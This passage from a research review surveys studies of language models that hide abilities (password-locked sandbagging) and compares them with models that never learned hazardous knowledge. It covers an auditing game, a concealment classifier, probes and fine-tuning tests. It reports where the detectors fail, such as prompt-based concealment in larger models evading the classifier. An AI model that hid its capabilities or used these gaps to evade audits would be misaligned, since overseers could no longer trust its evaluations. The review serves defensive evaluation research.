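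Training on one category of mathematics problems also unlocked the others. Similar transfer occurred on MMLU and between mathematics and programming, often even when each subject had its own password. Training on a subject that had never been locked did little to unlock the locked ones. In unlearned models, by contrast, training on Wikipedia text was enough to undo circuit breaking and to restore an RMU model's biology score.

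The ability was harder to recover without good examples. Fine-tuning on answers from a mediocre model did not restore full performance. Greenblatt and colleagues also tried only marking the model's own attempts as right or wrong, which worked well for programming but poorly for mathematics. The locked model was imitating a weak model that was very bad at mathematics, so it produced few correct attempts to reward.

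A lock added by fine-tuning might be unusually shallow. Greenblatt and colleagues checked this by training small models from scratch with the lock already in the data, on a task that applied simple functions to strings of digits. These models needed two to four times as many examples to unlock, but all of them eventually unlocked. The researchers warn that an ability hidden for other reasons may depend on the context in more complicated ways, and may be less prominent in the model than one that training has just reinforced.

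### An audit that includes innocent models

Finding a hidden ability in a model known to have one is easier than deciding whether an unfamiliar model is hiding anything. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) tested the second task. One team fine-tuned five versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Two hid abilities behind a password, and three hid nothing but had odd habits, such as using double negatives, meant to confuse an auditor. A second team had to work out which models were hiding abilities.

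In the first phase, the auditors could read the models' answers, try different prompts and use probes for deception, but they could not train the models. After up to 160 hours of work, they had classified one of the five models correctly. They had wrongly flagged all three models that were hiding nothing and missed one of the two that were hiding something. The probes correctly flagged one hiding model on many tasks, but the odd habits also triggered them, and the auditors found it hard to know how far to trust the readings.

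In the second phase the auditors could fine-tune the models, and training on a single correct example restored the full performance of every hiding model. This sometimes also raised the scores of models that weren't hiding anything, so the auditors still classified only two of the five correctly. Training on a task that the model wasn't hiding did not work reliably, much as Greenblatt and colleagues had found.

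Training reveals the ability whatever the explanation, which is useful to a developer who wants to know what a model can do. It is a less reliable test of concealment, because a model that hides nothing may also improve after training on an example, by learning the format or getting better at the task. The auditors had a weaker model that they knew wasn't hiding anything, but they needed one that matched the suspected models in everything except the hiding. The study covered ten models across a practice game and the final game, with a single team of auditors, so it can't be used to estimate error rates.

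### Looking for concealment in unrelated text

*Seamless Deception* (Ashok, Armstrong and May, 2026) applies a classifier to short stories that a model has written, to predict whether the model is concealing knowledge of some other subject. The classifier uses neither hidden states nor questions about the concealed subject, so it suits an auditor who can reach a model only through its provider and doesn't know which subject to ask about.

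Ashok and colleagues made models of 7 to 12 billion parameters hide their knowledge of one of five harmless subjects, such as athletes or cities. They either trained the model to hide it unless a password appeared or instructed the model to hide it in the prompt. They trained the classifier on stories from other models hiding other subjects, then tested it on a new combination of model and subject.

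The detector caught concealment by training more than 95% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. It usually failed on concealment by prompt, and its accuracy there was at most 73% even when it was trained on stories from the audited model. Ten computer science students who saw labelled examples from the audited models were right 64% of the time for concealment by prompt and 70% for concealment by training, but they rarely agreed about individual stories.

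The classifier could not detect prompt-based concealment in larger models. With Llama-3-70B, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-5, it gave every story the same label and so scored no better than chance, even though it had trained on stories from the same model. A larger classifier didn't help. In the Qwen3 family (0.6 to 32 billion parameters), prompt-based concealment became harder to detect as model size increased, while concealment by training stayed easy to detect at every size.

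The high scores for training-based concealment are probably weak evidence that the classifier detects concealment. Ashok and colleagues found that the training had made the models less fluent and more repetitive, and their honest examples all came from models that had not had this training. The classifier may therefore have learned to recognise damage from fine-tuning. If so, it would also wrongly flag a model that had lost its knowledge through an equally damaging procedure. Including honest models with similar fine-tuning, as Taylor and colleagues did, would show whether that happens.

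An auditor who controls the input can easily remedy the failure on prompts. An instruction in the prompt doesn't change the weights, so removing it removes the concealment. Ashok and colleagues recommend this kind of direct access, but it wouldn't help with concealment that training has built into the weights.

### The two groups on the same tests

No study has run the same set of tests on both kinds of model. We can still compare the results if we keep in mind that they come from different models and tasks.

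| Test | Never learned | Known to hide |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | Filtered language models do poorly, but better than a circuit-broken model on multiple choice | About as good as the weak model they copy |
| Fine-tuning on other subjects | No change in language models; a partial gain in protein models | Little change |
| Fine-tuning on the target | Thousands of steps in language models; under $80 of computing for protein models | One example for long answers, a few hundred for multiple choice |
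| Probes | A correlation of 0.46 in Evo 2, possibly from general features | One hiding model flagged for deception, with false alarms on innocent ones |
| Similarity of hidden states to a reference | Not measured in these models | Not measured in these models |

Fine-tuning on harmless text does not separate models that never learned from models that hide their knowledge, although it works well for exposing failures of unlearning methods. Wikipedia text left the filtered language models unchanged, and training on unlocked subjects left the password-locked models mostly locked. If an unlearned model's knowledge doesn't return after fine-tuning on harmless text, the model could therefore have lost the knowledge or could still be hiding it. Fine-tuning on correct examples from the target subject separates the two groups much better, provided the reference model gets the same examples.

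The probe results also don't separate models that never learned from models that hide knowledge. The probe on Evo 2 predicted a property, while the probes in the audit were meant to detect signs of deception, so a high reading meant something different for each. None of these studies trained a probe to read the hidden answers from a password-locked model, although entering the password would reveal the answers needed to check the probe.

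### Comparisons that researchers could now make

The most useful missing experiment would compare a model that never learned hazardous knowledge with one that hides it. O'Brien and colleagues have published their filtered and unfiltered models. A researcher could put a password lock on the unfiltered model and train it to copy the filtered one whenever the password is absent. Without the password, the two would give similar answers to hazardous questions, but only the locked model would still contain the knowledge. Researchers could run every disputed test on this pair, and on a circuit-broken or RMU version of the unfiltered model as a third case. If a CKA score or a probe couldn't distinguish the locked model from the filtered one, it couldn't serve as proof of forgetting.

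A simpler experiment would compare hidden states in the filtered models with those in the unlearned ones. O'Brien and colleagues say that little research has examined how ignorance looks inside a language model, and they offer their models for studying this. The comparison would also show whether a model without hazardous knowledge represents hazardous and benign text alike, as the usual internal test assumes.

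*The Geometry of Ignorance* (Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues, 2026) uses invented people in place of a model that never learned about the subject, because training such a model from scratch costs too much. Its measure takes the hidden state for a question about a named subject and subtracts the hidden state for the same question without the name. These differences should point in similar directions across questions if the model has learned about the subject, and scatter if it hasn't. Across ten language models, the differences scattered much more for TOFU's fictitious authors than for Harry Potter.

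Knowledge may not be the only cause. The 96 Harry Potter questions concern one fictional world, whereas 100 TOFU questions must cover at least five authors, since TOFU has only 20 questions about each. Differences that represent several people could scatter even if the model knew all of them well. Asking O'Brien and colleagues' filtered and unfiltered models the same biology questions would remove this problem, because only the models' knowledge would vary.

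Peleg and colleagues also applied the measure to models after unlearning. Greater scatter was associated with less recovery when an attacker put examples in the prompt, with a rank correlation of about −0.5 over some 45 runs, but the direction of the relationship depended on the kind of attack. They did not test whether the measure predicts recovery through fine-tuning. A password-locked model would be a hard test of the measure, because using the password shows that the knowledge is present. The measure should therefore indicate that the subject is known even when the password is not given.
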